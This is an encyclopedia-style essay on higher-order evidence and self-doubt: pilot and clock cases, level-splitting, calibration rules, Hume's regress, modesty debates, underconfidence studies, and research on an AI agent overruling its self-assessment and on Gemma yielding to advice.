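The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four possible verdicts on the pilot once she has seen the altimeter. The labels in the left-hand column are only for convenience.

| | Justified in believing she has enough fuel? | Justified in believing her readings support this? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing firm | Yes | Yes |
| Backing down | No | No |
| Splitting | Yes | No |
| Reverse splitting | No | Yes |

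Reverse splitting is the least plausible, because if she is justified in thinking her readings show that she has enough fuel, she has a good reason to believe that she does.

Standing firm can be sensible when the challenge is an obscure philosophical argument for doubting everything. As a general policy, it would mean never changing one's mind when there is evidence of a mistake, which is dangerous when flying an aeroplane. But the philosopher Richard Feldman accepts that standing firm might be a way of respecting the evidence if her sum was in fact correct.

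Backing down is cautious, but it makes a pilot who has plenty of oxygen and did the sum correctly lose a justified belief. Any misleading evidence can have this effect. She might recover the belief by getting more evidence, such as a normal reading from a finger oximeter.

Epistemic akrasia is believing something while judging that one isn't justified in believing it. It is the counterpart in belief of practical akrasia. Suppose a pilot believes that she has enough fuel but doubts that her evidence supports this. If she concludes that her belief is unjustified but keeps it, she is epistemically akratic. Someone who is merely unsure whether a belief is justified isn't akratic, and neither is a detective who follows up a hunch without believing it.

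In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum starts from the principle that akrasia is always irrational, which he thinks most philosophers accept. The principle implies that it is irrational for the pilot to hold the belief while judging it unjustified, but it doesn't settle whether the pilot should give up the belief or the judgment.

### The case for giving up the belief

Feldman, Christensen and Horowitz think the warning defeats the pilot's belief, meaning that it takes away her justification for it. Feldman gives the example of the thought "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support this." This thought can't be both true and reasonable, because if her evidence doesn't support the belief that she has enough fuel, she has no good reason to hold it. A pilot who noticed herself thinking this would know that if the thought was true, it was unreasonable.

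Horowitz asks how an akratic pilot could explain her own success. She thinks her belief is true and that her evidence doesn't support it, so she must think she got lucky. If low oxygen made her keep the belief, she must even be glad of the hypoxia, since with a clear head she would have followed her evidence to a false conclusion. In *Evidence as a guide to truth*, Horowitz (2014) argues more generally that believing what one's evidence supports is the best way to find out what the world is like. If that is right, a pilot who thinks her evidence doesn't support a belief has a reason to doubt that belief.

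It would also be irresponsible for her to rely on the sum when taking passengers across the ocean. This suggests something is wrong with the belief, though it might only show that she needs to be surer than usual when lives are at stake.

The main drawback of this position is that she has to set aside a calculation that is still in front of her and may be correct. Otherwise she could use it to argue that she is immune to hypoxia, which would beg the question just as the sleepless doctor's argument did. Christensen accepts this drawback because he thinks rationality requires her both to believe what her evidence entails and to heed the warning. She can't do both, and the best she can do is lower her confidence.

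But she must not set aside too much. If people had to give up every belief they had no independent reason to trust, they might have to give up all their moral beliefs, since it is hard to check those without relying on some of them. Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova avoid this by requiring people to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to think they are *mistaken*, as the altimeter gives the pilot.

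### The case for giving up the self-criticism

Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is irrational but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His argument is short:

1. Suppose someone's situation requires her to hold a certain belief, but also allows her to think that rationality forbids it.
2. If she thinks this and doesn't hold the belief, she lacks a belief that her situation requires.
3. If she thinks this and does hold the belief, she is akratic.
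4. She is irrational either way, so no situation can both require a belief and allow her to think that it is forbidden.

Titelbaum extends this to the thesis that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." A person can be rational and wrong about whether it will rain, because evidence about the weather can mislead her. But according to Titelbaum, her total evidence can never make it rational to hold a false belief about what rationality requires. He limits the thesis to truths she could in principle know by reflection. It doesn't cover someone who has forgotten what evidence she has.

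Titelbaum raises a puzzle for the view, which may seem obvious, that a trusted teacher could mislead a student about how to reason. Suppose rationality required people to believe whatever a trustworthy source told them, and such a source then said that it is irrational to believe what sources say. Anyone who followed the rule would believe this, and would then have to conclude that she shouldn't believe it, because a source told her.

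The rule could make an exception for statements that contradict it, but this isn't enough. Suppose a woman can see that she has hands, and a trustworthy source tells her that either it is irrational to believe sources or she has no hands. The statement doesn't contradict the rule, so she believes it. Together with what she can see, it implies that it is irrational to believe sources, and she is akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that every rule about what to believe needs an exception for *all* false claims about rationality.

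This is a strong argument against being rationally mistaken about the rules, but its implications for the pilot are less clear. The argument starts from a belief that her situation requires, and Feldman could say that her situation no longer requires the belief about fuel once she has seen the altimeter. Titelbaum answers that anyone who lets such evidence change what rationality requires must allow false beliefs about what it requires in some other situation. For the pilot, that might be the situation a minute earlier, when the readings did support her conclusion. But she could be unsure whether the readings supported it without believing that they didn't, and Titelbaum's thesis, as he states it, forbids only false beliefs.

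A defender of this position can add that the warning misleads the pilot if she calculated correctly and is superfluous if she didn't, since her readings already required her to think again. But the pilot doesn't know whether she calculated correctly, and a warning can be useful to someone who has overlooked what her evidence already requires. Two pilots, one with a correct sum and one with a wrong one, might feel equally clear-headed, so telling them both to stand by the sum if it is correct would help neither.

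### The case for keeping both

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson think the pilot's belief and her self-criticism can both be rational. The readings support the belief about fuel, and the altimeter supports the belief that she has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this level-splitting. An advantage is that she doesn't have to ignore any of her evidence.

Weatherson argues that a rule doesn't stop applying to someone just because she has evidence that she hasn't followed it. He gives the example of Frances, who correctly believes that one should lie to prevent a serious crime. At university, brilliant professors give her much better arguments that lying is wrong. A man with an axe then comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie and should also believe that it would be wrong to lie.

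Titelbaum replies that anything that makes the professors' word a good reason to believe lying is wrong also makes it a good reason not to lie. If the reasons for lying are strong enough to outweigh the professors' word, they should also count against what the professors say. Weatherson's example therefore depends on a difference between reasons for belief and reasons for action that he would have to defend separately.

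Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is harder to answer. Suppose the rule is "believe what your readings entail, unless you have evidence that you are impaired." The pilot might get evidence that she has misapplied the exception. The rule would then need another exception, and she might get evidence that she has misapplied that one too. Either the exceptions never end or they end in a rule that no evidence about her reasoning can defeat. If there can be such a rule, it is unclear why "believe what your readings entail" couldn't have been one from the start.

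One reply is that some rules are more basic than others, so warnings might not undermine a rule about how to treat warnings, even though they can undermine a rule about fuel gauges. Elga makes an exception of this kind. Christensen instead says that people should keep following the rule about warnings even when they rationally doubt it. But someone who does this reasons in a way she suspects is irrational, so Christensen has to accept that akrasia can sometimes be rational.

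### The unmarked clock

Some philosophers who think the pilot should back down accept akrasia in a case invented by Timothy Williamson. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose single hand jumps from one minute to the next. She can see that the hand points near 20 but can't tell exactly where.

To put numbers on it, suppose her eyesight justifies 50% confidence in the minute the hand really points to and 25% in each of the minutes beside it. The hand points to 20, and Chloe has exactly the confidence she should. She also knows how good her eyesight is. She can work out that if the hand points to 19 or 21, she should be only 25% sure of 20. Her best estimate of how sure she ought to be that it points to 20 is therefore

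(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.375.

She is 50% sure, which is the right level of confidence, but her best estimate of that level is 37.5%. She can tell that her confidence isn't too low and may be too high.

Horowitz argues that this is harmless because Chloe can predict that what is rational to believe will differ from what is true. Her confidence in 20 is too high only if the hand points somewhere else, and she has already allowed for that by being no more than 50% sure. The pilot hasn't allowed for hypoxia in the same way.

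The ban on akrasia therefore seems to need at least some exceptions. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, goes further and rejects the general claim that a person's opinions must agree with her opinions about what she ought to think. Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, instead defend a ban on believing something while believing that one's evidence doesn't support it. Others reject the clock example itself because they think a rational person can't be unsure what her evidence is or what it supports.

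### Bootstrapping

The best-known objection to level-splitting is that it would let the pilot become nearly certain of her own reliability without any independent check on her sums. Suppose she starts out thinking she is equally likely to be immune to hypoxia or to get only half her sums right, like other pilots at this altitude. She does ten different sums during the flight, keeps her belief in each answer, and so counts all ten as correct. If she were impaired, she would get all ten right only about once in a thousand times, so by Bayes' rule she should now be 99.9% sure that she is immune.

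The pilot hasn't checked any of the answers. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, and Horowitz argues that if the pilot can rationally keep one such belief, it is hard to explain why she can't go on to reason this way.

Lasonen-Aarnio's account of good dispositions offers a partial reply. She judges dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations, by how often they lead to knowledge or true belief. The pilot's belief may be justified, but in keeping it she shows a tendency to ignore warnings about her reasoning. Most such warnings are right, so people with this tendency do worse than people who heed the warnings. We can therefore criticise the pilot even if she happens to be right this time.

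Backing down only when the warning is right would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks such a disposition is "not normally humanly feasible". A climber who double-checked her equipment only when she had made a mistake would need to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to make from the best plan to follow exactly. If someone needs to leave at 10:30 but always runs late, "leave at 10:00" may be the best plan for her to make, though "leave at 10:30" would be the best plan to follow exactly. Likewise, backing down may be the best plan to make for a pilot who knows she is fallible, even if following her readings perfectly would lead to more accurate beliefs. Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, the best one might be to eat a sandwich before thinking, which is not a principle of rational belief.

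These replies explain why ignoring the altimeter is a bad habit, but they don't fully answer the bootstrapping objection. If each of the pilot's ten beliefs is justified, it is still unclear why she isn't entitled to count them as ten correct answers.

### Matching confidence to reliability

If the pilot should lower her confidence, she needs to know by how much. Some philosophers suggest that people should trust their own judgment as they would a thermometer, only as far as it is reliable. In the simplest version of this rule, a person's credence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself before she thought about the question. If pilots at her altitude get such sums right half the time, she should be 50% confident in her answer.

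Roush's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and is sure that the murderer is number three in a line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially if they were under stress. It seems wrong for her to ignore this research, but also wrong to throw out what she saw.

Roush's own rule uses the calibration curve, which relates a person's credence x to the real chance y that her belief is true:

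P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

If claims that the witness believes to degree x have a real chance y of being true, her credence in them should become y. Suppose she is 95% sure of an identification, and learns that identifications made with that much confidence in her circumstances are right 70% of the time. She should then be 70% sure. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, she can use the average, which is also 70%.

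Roush derives the rule from the principle that a person's credence in a claim should match what she takes to be its objective chance. The witness knows that she is 95% sure and that such claims have a 70% chance of being true, so she infers that this one does too. That inference is safe only if she knows of nothing else that makes her more or less than 70% reliable. If number three has been her neighbour for twenty years, for example, research on how well people identify strangers may be a poor guide.

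What she saw still matters because it shapes her initial confidence, which determines which point on the curve applies. If she had started out 60% sure, she would need the figure for people who are 60% sure. The rule can also raise her confidence if she learns that she is usually right more often than she expects.

The main objection is that agents get no credit under a rule of this kind for reading the evidence correctly, as the case of Anton and Ana illustrated. Christensen replies that we can still call Anton more rational, because he did every step properly and Ana didn't. The amended rule, which Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz prefer, ties confidence to what the evidence really favours, so Ana can't follow it. She can apply Roush's rule, because it starts from the credence she actually has. Roush's rule is therefore better advice for someone in doubt, while the amended rule is better for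 judging who reasoned well.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs adds that estimates of reliability must account for how often each possible answer is true. Suppose 95% of flights on a route have enough fuel to reach the further airport, and hypoxia makes a pilot's calculation no better than a coin toss. If she concludes that she has enough fuel, she should be 95% confident that she does, because her calculation provides no evidence and almost every flight has enough. If she were only 50% confident because half of all such calculations are right, she would be ignoring what she knows about the route.

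A person who matches her confidence to her reliability can still be akratic, because reliability concerns how often she is right, not whether her evidence justifies her belief. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) compares two ways of accommodating higher-order evidence and finds that the more promising one makes akrasia more common than philosophers sometimes suppose. He suggests this might not be a bad thing.

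### An AI agent that overrules its self-assessment

Lasonen-Aarnio's case for backing down assumes that people can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that some AI agents might be able to tell them apart, and that such an agent would do better to keep some conclusions it judges unjustified.

Agolli imagines an agent that inspects the code of a widely used software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a mistake. The warning happens to be wrong, but the agent accepts it when assessing its own reasoning. Designers could build in a veto that makes the agent withdraw every conclusion it judges to be unjustified. Agolli asks whether the veto would make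 the agent more accurate.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 warnings of this kind. Its reasoning was unsound in the 900 cases where the warning was accurate, and sound in the other 100. The agent gains one point for keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion, loses one for keeping an unsoundly reasoned one, and gets nothing for giving a conclusion up. It also has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that its self-assessment can't access. This signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones.

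| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion (deference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, deference would be much the better of the two remaining policies. With it, deference is no longer best.

How good the signal has to be depends on the stakes. If a proportion π of the warned conclusions are sound, keeping a sound one is worth v and keeping an unsound one costs w, the signal beats deference when it is more than

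(1 − π)w / (πv)

times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones. In the example this threshold is 9, and the signal is 19 times as common. But if keeping an unsound conclusion cost three points instead of one, the threshold would be 27, and following the signal would score 95 − 135 = −40. Agolli's result therefore holds only where mistakes are fairly cheap compared with the value of being right.

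### Right 920 times and still a bad judge

So far the self-assessment has only repeated the evaluator's warning. Agolli then gives it information of its own, from a fallible check on the agent's reasoning. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The agent still uses only the signal to decide which conclusions to keep.

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Self-assessment |
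|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But a veto makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the reasoning was sound in 57 of them. The veto would therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it made a difference, and it would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

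This happens because the cases of disagreement aren't a random sample. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is mostly present when the reasoning was sound. Most of the self-assessment's 920 correct verdicts are on the 836 bad conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway. The total is also only slightly better than the 900 correct verdicts that a self-assessment would get by rejecting everything.

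The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent gains a point for each conclusion it reports that rests on sound reasoning and loses a point for each that doesn't. It can check the reasoning before reporting, but loses 0.2 points for each check. Reporting the 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects without checking them would score 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would reduce the score from 38 − 1 = 37 points to 38 − 7.8 = 30.2. The agent therefore does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only the 101 that its self-assessment rejects.

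Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment is a reason to examine a conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Designers should require withdrawal only if they have evidence that this improves results among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. The assessment should perhaps also affect the agent's actions more than its beliefs. An agent might reasonably keep a conclusion but wait for someone to check it before taking an irreversible step.

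### Conflict alone doesn't show what to fix

In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment rightly rejects the conclusion, and the agent should drop it but doesn't. The conflict looks just like the one in the software case, so a designer who sees only that an agent and its self-assessment disagree can't tell which of them to correct.

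Training an agent to make its beliefs agree with its self-assessment doesn't solve this. The agent could satisfy the training by reasoning better, but it could also approve whatever it already believes, which would make its self-assessment useless for finding mistakes. Agreement could also fall when an agent improves, for instance if it started to notice errors that it used to miss.

Agolli's example supports keeping some conclusions that a self-assessment rejects, but it doesn't show that akrasia is valuable in itself. As he accepts, an agent would do just as well if its self-assessment could use the signal and approved all 140 conclusions, as long as it still marked the doubtful ones for checking. That agent would have no conflict between its conclusions and its self-assessment, so someone who thinks akrasia is always irrational could accept all his figures and say that the self-assessment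 in his example needs better information.

It is also unclear whether AI agents have the beliefs that akrasia requires. A language model might output that a function is exploitable and then, in response to another prompt, that its analysis doesn't justify this. Agolli doesn't count that as akrasia, since the model may just have answered two prompts differently. He would want to see the agent rely on the conclusion in further reasoning, while its self-assessment affects how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check. But his objection to the veto would apply even if the conclusion and the self-assessment were just separate processes in one system.

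Nobody has yet shown that the signal Agolli needs exists. It must track the quality of the agent's reasoning, continue to do so after a credible warning, and affect which beliefs the agent keeps without being available to its self-assessment. Some studies have found information inside language models about whether their answers are correct, and Kumaran and colleagues linked a model's confidence to whether it changed its answer after contrary advice. But whether an answer is correct doesn't establish whether the reasoning behind it was good. To look for the signal, Agolli proposes testing agents on true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false conclusions reached by good reasoning. Researchers could then change the signal directly and see whether the agent changes which beliefs it keeps while its self-assessment stays the same.

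## Too little confidence in one's own reasoning

The pilot who looks at her altimeter has a good reason to doubt her calculation. People can also doubt sound reasoning without good reason, or more than their reasons justify. This underconfidence is as much an error as overconfidence, though it is easier to mistake for a virtue.

### Humility, caution and politeness

Humility about one's reasoning means recognising how often it goes wrong. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 90% of the time is humble enough if she expects one in ten to be wrong. Expecting four in ten to be wrong wouldn't make her humbler, and it would make her estimate of her own reliability less accurate.

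Caution when the stakes are high can also look like underconfidence. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that a drug is safe for a patient, and giving it if it is unsafe would be 50 times as bad as waiting a day for a test. The expected harm of giving it now is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times the harm of waiting, so she should wait, even though her confidence may be right. She would be underconfident if she took her hesitation as a sign that the drug was probably unsafe.

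People also understate their confidence to others. A junior doctor who tells a consultant that "it might be an embolism" may be 95% sure but want to be polite or avoid blame. She misleads the consultant about how sure she is, but she hasn't misjudged her own reasoning. A language model's stated confidence can likewise differ from the probability it assigns to its answer.

Someone whose private confidence is lower than her accuracy may still have reasoned well. For example, the hard-easy effect leads sensible people to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes.

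### Hume's regress

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that people who took their own fallibility seriously would end up believing nothing. Someone reasons her way to a conclusion and thinks it probable. She knows that she sometimes reasons badly, so she judges how reliable she was and lowers her confidence. But she may have made a mistake in that judgement too, so she has to assess it and lower her confidence again. Hume thought these reductions would never stop and would lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

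He didn't expect this to happen to anyone. He thought people can't stop forming beliefs any more than they can stop breathing, and he took the argument to show that belief doesn't depend on reasoning alone.

The argument goes wrong at the first reduction. Suppose a doctor has answered a yes-or-no question. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her judgement is in good order, in which case it is 90% reliable, and a 20% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. It is tempting to multiply 0.8 by 0.9 and get 0.72, but this ignores the chance that she is right by luck. Her credence should be

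(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82.

Repeated doubt also could not reduce confidence in every belief to zero. Her credences in "embolism" and "no embolism" must add up to 1, so if one falls, the other must rise.

A defender of Hume could say that repeated doubt should lower a reasoner's credence to 0.5, where she has no opinion either way. Suppose she starts at 0.9, and at every level there is a 20% chance that the assessment below it is worthless and should leave her at 0.5. Her credence falls to 0.82, then to 0.76 and 0.70, and keeps approaching 0.5. But this assumes that each new doubt is as serious as the last. If each is a fifth the size of the one before (20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on), her credence never falls below 0.80, even after infinitely many doubts.

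Further doubts can also raise her credence. Suppose she wonders whether 80% was the right figure for the chance that her judgement is in order. If she decides that 70% and 90% are equally likely, the average is still 80% and her credence stays at 0.82. If she decides that 80% and 100% are equally likely, the average is 90% and her credence rises to 0.86. She used the judgement she distrusts to arrive at the 80%, so the figure could be too low as well as too high. To lower her credence, she would need a reason to think the figure was too high, and the bare fact that she might be wrong isn't such a reason.

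### The case for deferring to others

Other people's opinions can provide the independent evidence that Hume's doubter lacks. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start with the same credences can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, their credences must be equal. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the argument to reasoners who meet weaker conditions. Real people don't start with the same credences, but a lasting disagreement between two honest and well-informed people is still a sign that at least one may have made a mistake, and neither should assume it was the other.

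Most people who trust their own judgement over everyone else's can't be right to do so. If half of a group is 90% confident that a claim is true and the other half is 90% confident that it is false, their average accuracy is 50% and their average confidence is 40 points too high. They would do better on average if each half moved its confidence towards the other's.

Taking other people's judgments seriously can make someone more sure. Suppose two doctors each start out 50% confident in a diagnosis and reach 80% on independent evidence. Each doctor's evidence favours the diagnosis by four to one, so the combined evidence favours it by sixteen to one, and both should be about 94% confident. If they averaged their probabilities and stayed at 80%, they would be underconfident.

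### The case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, argues against what he calls "modest epistemology". On this view, someone who thinks she reasons well should expect to be only as reliable as the average person who believes the same of themselves, whatever else she knows about her methods. Yudkowsky objects that this ignores evidence. If she has studied common biases and practised avoiding them, she should take that into account when she estimates her reliability.

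A defender of modesty can reply that any crank would say the same. Yudkowsky answers that cranks can misuse any rule of reasoning, and that trying to design one they can't misuse won't produce good rules for anyone else.

Yudkowsky also argues that modesty has absurd consequences. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers often think they are awake. If a person could consider only the fact that she thinks she is awake, she should be about 33% confident that she is dreaming. Yudkowsky also asked someone who held a modest view why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and the person answered "just no". Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who makes such exceptions is already using his own judgement to decide when to rely on it. If he says that he defers only to scientists, a believer can say that she defers only to priests.

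The dreaming example is less damaging to the case for deference than it looks. Being awake gives a person evidence that dreamers don't have, such as a stable and detailed world around her. But it is much less clear that good reasoning feels different from bad reasoning, as the case of the two clear-headed pilots showed. Defenders of deference can also choose a narrower group than everyone on Earth, such as people who have studied the question or predicted similar things well. The dispute is then about how narrow the group may be, and someone who narrows it until only she is left has assumed her own superiority without showing it.

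Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence both for deferring to others and for trusting one's own judgment. Combined forecasts usually beat almost every individual forecaster, which favours deference. But some individuals beat the average participant year after year, and they would do worse if they gave everyone's opinion equal weight.

Yudkowsky himself defers to some people. He once spent about two months preparing a written lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise one and see what happened. He had listened to her reasons and decided that he was more likely to be right, so when the lesson failed, he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them to trust. After that, he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Deferring to whoever had the more impressive public record would not have helped,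 because Yudkowsky's was more impressive at the time.

This seems a better policy than general modesty or general self-trust. It relies on how well particular people have judged particular kinds of question, and that record can favor someone else's judgment over one's own.

### Fear of failing

Yudkowsky uses the term "anxious underconfidence" for a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the harm failure would do. One person he advised had programmed in every previous job, but thought it would take three months of practice to be ready for a demanding interview. Another liked physics but was training to be a nurse, because they were sure they could do nursing. Yudkowsky thinks the telltale sign is that a person expects to fail but doesn't test this, even when the test would take little effort and failure would do little harm.

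Fear of failure is different from underconfidence. If someone correctly thinks she has a 50% chance of passing an interview but stays away because rejection would hurt, a better estimate of her ability wouldn't help her. If she thinks her chance is 10% when it is really 50%, she is underconfident, and a trial interview might correct her estimate.

Yudkowsky estimates that about 90% of the advice he gives in person on this subject is to be less underconfident. His estimate is weak evidence of how common the problem is in general, because people who seek career advice from him aren't a random sample. He also suspects that some people favour modesty because they dislike seeing others claim more status than they have, but he accepts that this wouldn't make the arguments for modesty wrong.

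### Correcting too far

Warnings about overconfidence can make people underconfident. The psychologists Galen Bodenhausen, Neil Macrae and Kurt Hugenberg wrote in 2003 that people can correct a bias properly only if they have a fairly accurate idea of its direction and size. Otherwise they may correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

Suppose a lecturer tells a class that people are typically 15 points too confident, and every student lowers her confidence by 15 points. This corrects the students who were 15 points too confident but makes those who were already calibrated 15 points underconfident.

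A person can also count the same warning twice. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of diagnoses that are right 75% of the time. She reads about overconfidence and lowers her confidence to 75%, which is correct. The next day a colleague tells her about the same research, and she lowers it to 60%, even though she has learned nothing new. Roush's rule for matching confidence to reliability doesn't permit the second step, because the calibration curve that justified the first correction described her confidence before she corrected it. She would need a new curve for her corrected confidence to justify another change.

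### Anxiety and depression

Rouault, Seow, Gillan and colleagues (2018), in *Psychiatric Symptom Dimensions Are Associated With Dissociable Shifts in Metacognition but Not Task Performance*, studied confidence in two general-population samples of 498 and 497 people. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, rated their confidence in each answer, and filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident, although they did no worse at the task. They were also somewhat better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People with more compulsive symptoms were more confident and had less insight into their errors.

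Low confidence is puzzling in people who perform well and can sense when they are right. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys, Dolan and colleagues (2025) studied how people use their confidence in single answers to judge their overall performance. They tested two samples, of 230 and 278 people, again from the general population. Frequent positive feedback raised people's overall estimates and frequent negative feedback lowered them, whether or not they had many symptoms of anxiety and depression. But in people with more of these symptoms, the overall estimate depended more on the answers they felt unsure about than on those they felt sure about.

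Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of five test answers and 60% sure of each of another five. Her expected score is 75%. If she gives the less certain answers twice as much weight when estimating her score, she will estimate 70%, even though her confidence in each answer was accurate. Taking more similar tests won't remove the error, because she will summarise each one in the same way.

Since these people responded normally to feedback, Katyal and colleagues suggest that targeted feedback could help restore their confidence. Both studies measured symptoms by questionnaire and neither sampled patients, so the findings may not apply to people with a diagnosed illness. The correlations also don't show whether low confidence leads to anxiety and depression or results from them.

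### Why underconfidence can last

An underconfident person may never get the feedback that would correct her. If she doesn't apply for a job because she underrates her chances, she won't find out whether she would have been hired, whereas someone who applies because she overrates her chances may be turned down and learn something.

The economist Cuimin Ba built a mathematical model of when mistaken views survive. An agent uses one view of the world to choose her actions while comparing it with a rival view. She switches if the rival view explains her observations much better than her current one. A view persists if there is some chance she eventually keeps it for good.

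*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) considers an investor who can buy a safe asset or one of several risky ones. An extreme pessimist thinks that even the best risky asset would earn less than the safe one. She always buys the safe asset, so she never sees evidence that she is wrong. An extreme optimist buys risky assets, gets returns too low for her view to explain, and eventually gives up that view. Extreme pessimism is therefore the more stable error, although mild versions of both can persist.

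A second application gives nearly the opposite result. A worker is sure of her own ability but wrong about it, and tries to infer her teammate's ability from their joint output. More effort is worthwhile if the teammate is good.

For example, suppose output is (effort + her ability) × the teammate's ability, her ability is 2 and the teammate's is 3. She can choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. Raising it from 1 to 2 is as bad for her as losing 2.5 units of output, and raising it from 2 to 3 is as bad as losing 3.9. Each step adds 3 units of output, because effort is multiplied by the teammate's ability, so her best effort is 2.

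If she thinks her ability is 3 and chooses an effort of 2, she expects output to be five times the teammate's ability. Output is 12, so she concludes that the teammate's ability is only 2.4. More effort now seems less worthwhile, so she cuts it to 1. Output falls to 9, which she expects to be four times the teammate's ability, so she lowers her estimate to 2.25. Her false view of her own ability fits everything she sees, so she has no reason to change anything.

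If she thinks her ability is 1, an output of 12 suggests that her teammate's ability is 4, so she raises her effort from 2 to 3. Output rises to 15, which suggests that the teammate's ability is only 3.75, so she lowers her effort to 2 again. As long as she underrates herself, no single estimate of the teammate's ability explains both results. Together, the results show that an extra unit of effort adds 3 units of output, so the teammate's ability must be 3 and her own must be 2.

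| Ability she thinks she has (really 2) | Estimate of teammate at effort 1 | At effort 2 | At effort 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.50 | Settles on effort 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 3.33 | Settles on effort 2 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.75 | Moves between 2 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 4.80 | 4.29 | Settles on effort 3 |

Ba proves that in this setting any degree of overconfidence can persist, and so can mild underconfidence. For greater underconfidence, ranges that can persist alternate with ranges that can't. In the example, a worker who thinks her ability is 0.5 is further from the truth than one who thinks it is 1, but she is less likely to discover her mistake. The *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) adds that the ranges that can't persist never shrink to nothing, however many effort levels the worker can choose from.

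*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a later version of the first paper, suggests that underconfidence needs less intervention than overconfidence because it is "self-correcting". This is too strong as general advice. The underconfident worker corrects herself only because she keeps working and sees the results, and someone who stops trying is more like the pessimistic investor. The model also assumes that extra effort is worth no more to an able worker than to a less able one. Many students think effort is worth more to talented people, and study less because they believe they have no talent.

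### Language models that give way to criticism

To test how language models respond to criticism, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city and recorded the probability it assigned to its answer. They then told it the answer and accuracy (from 50% to 100%) of another language model, which they had made up, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in some trials but not in others.

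Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden came just from answering the question afresh. But when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, the gap disappeared. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. It seems to have favoured the answer because it was its own. Mere copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in an easy task, Gemma usually corrected the mistake.

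Opposing advice had the opposite effect. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. A drop 2.58 times as large would take the model in this example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch.

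The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

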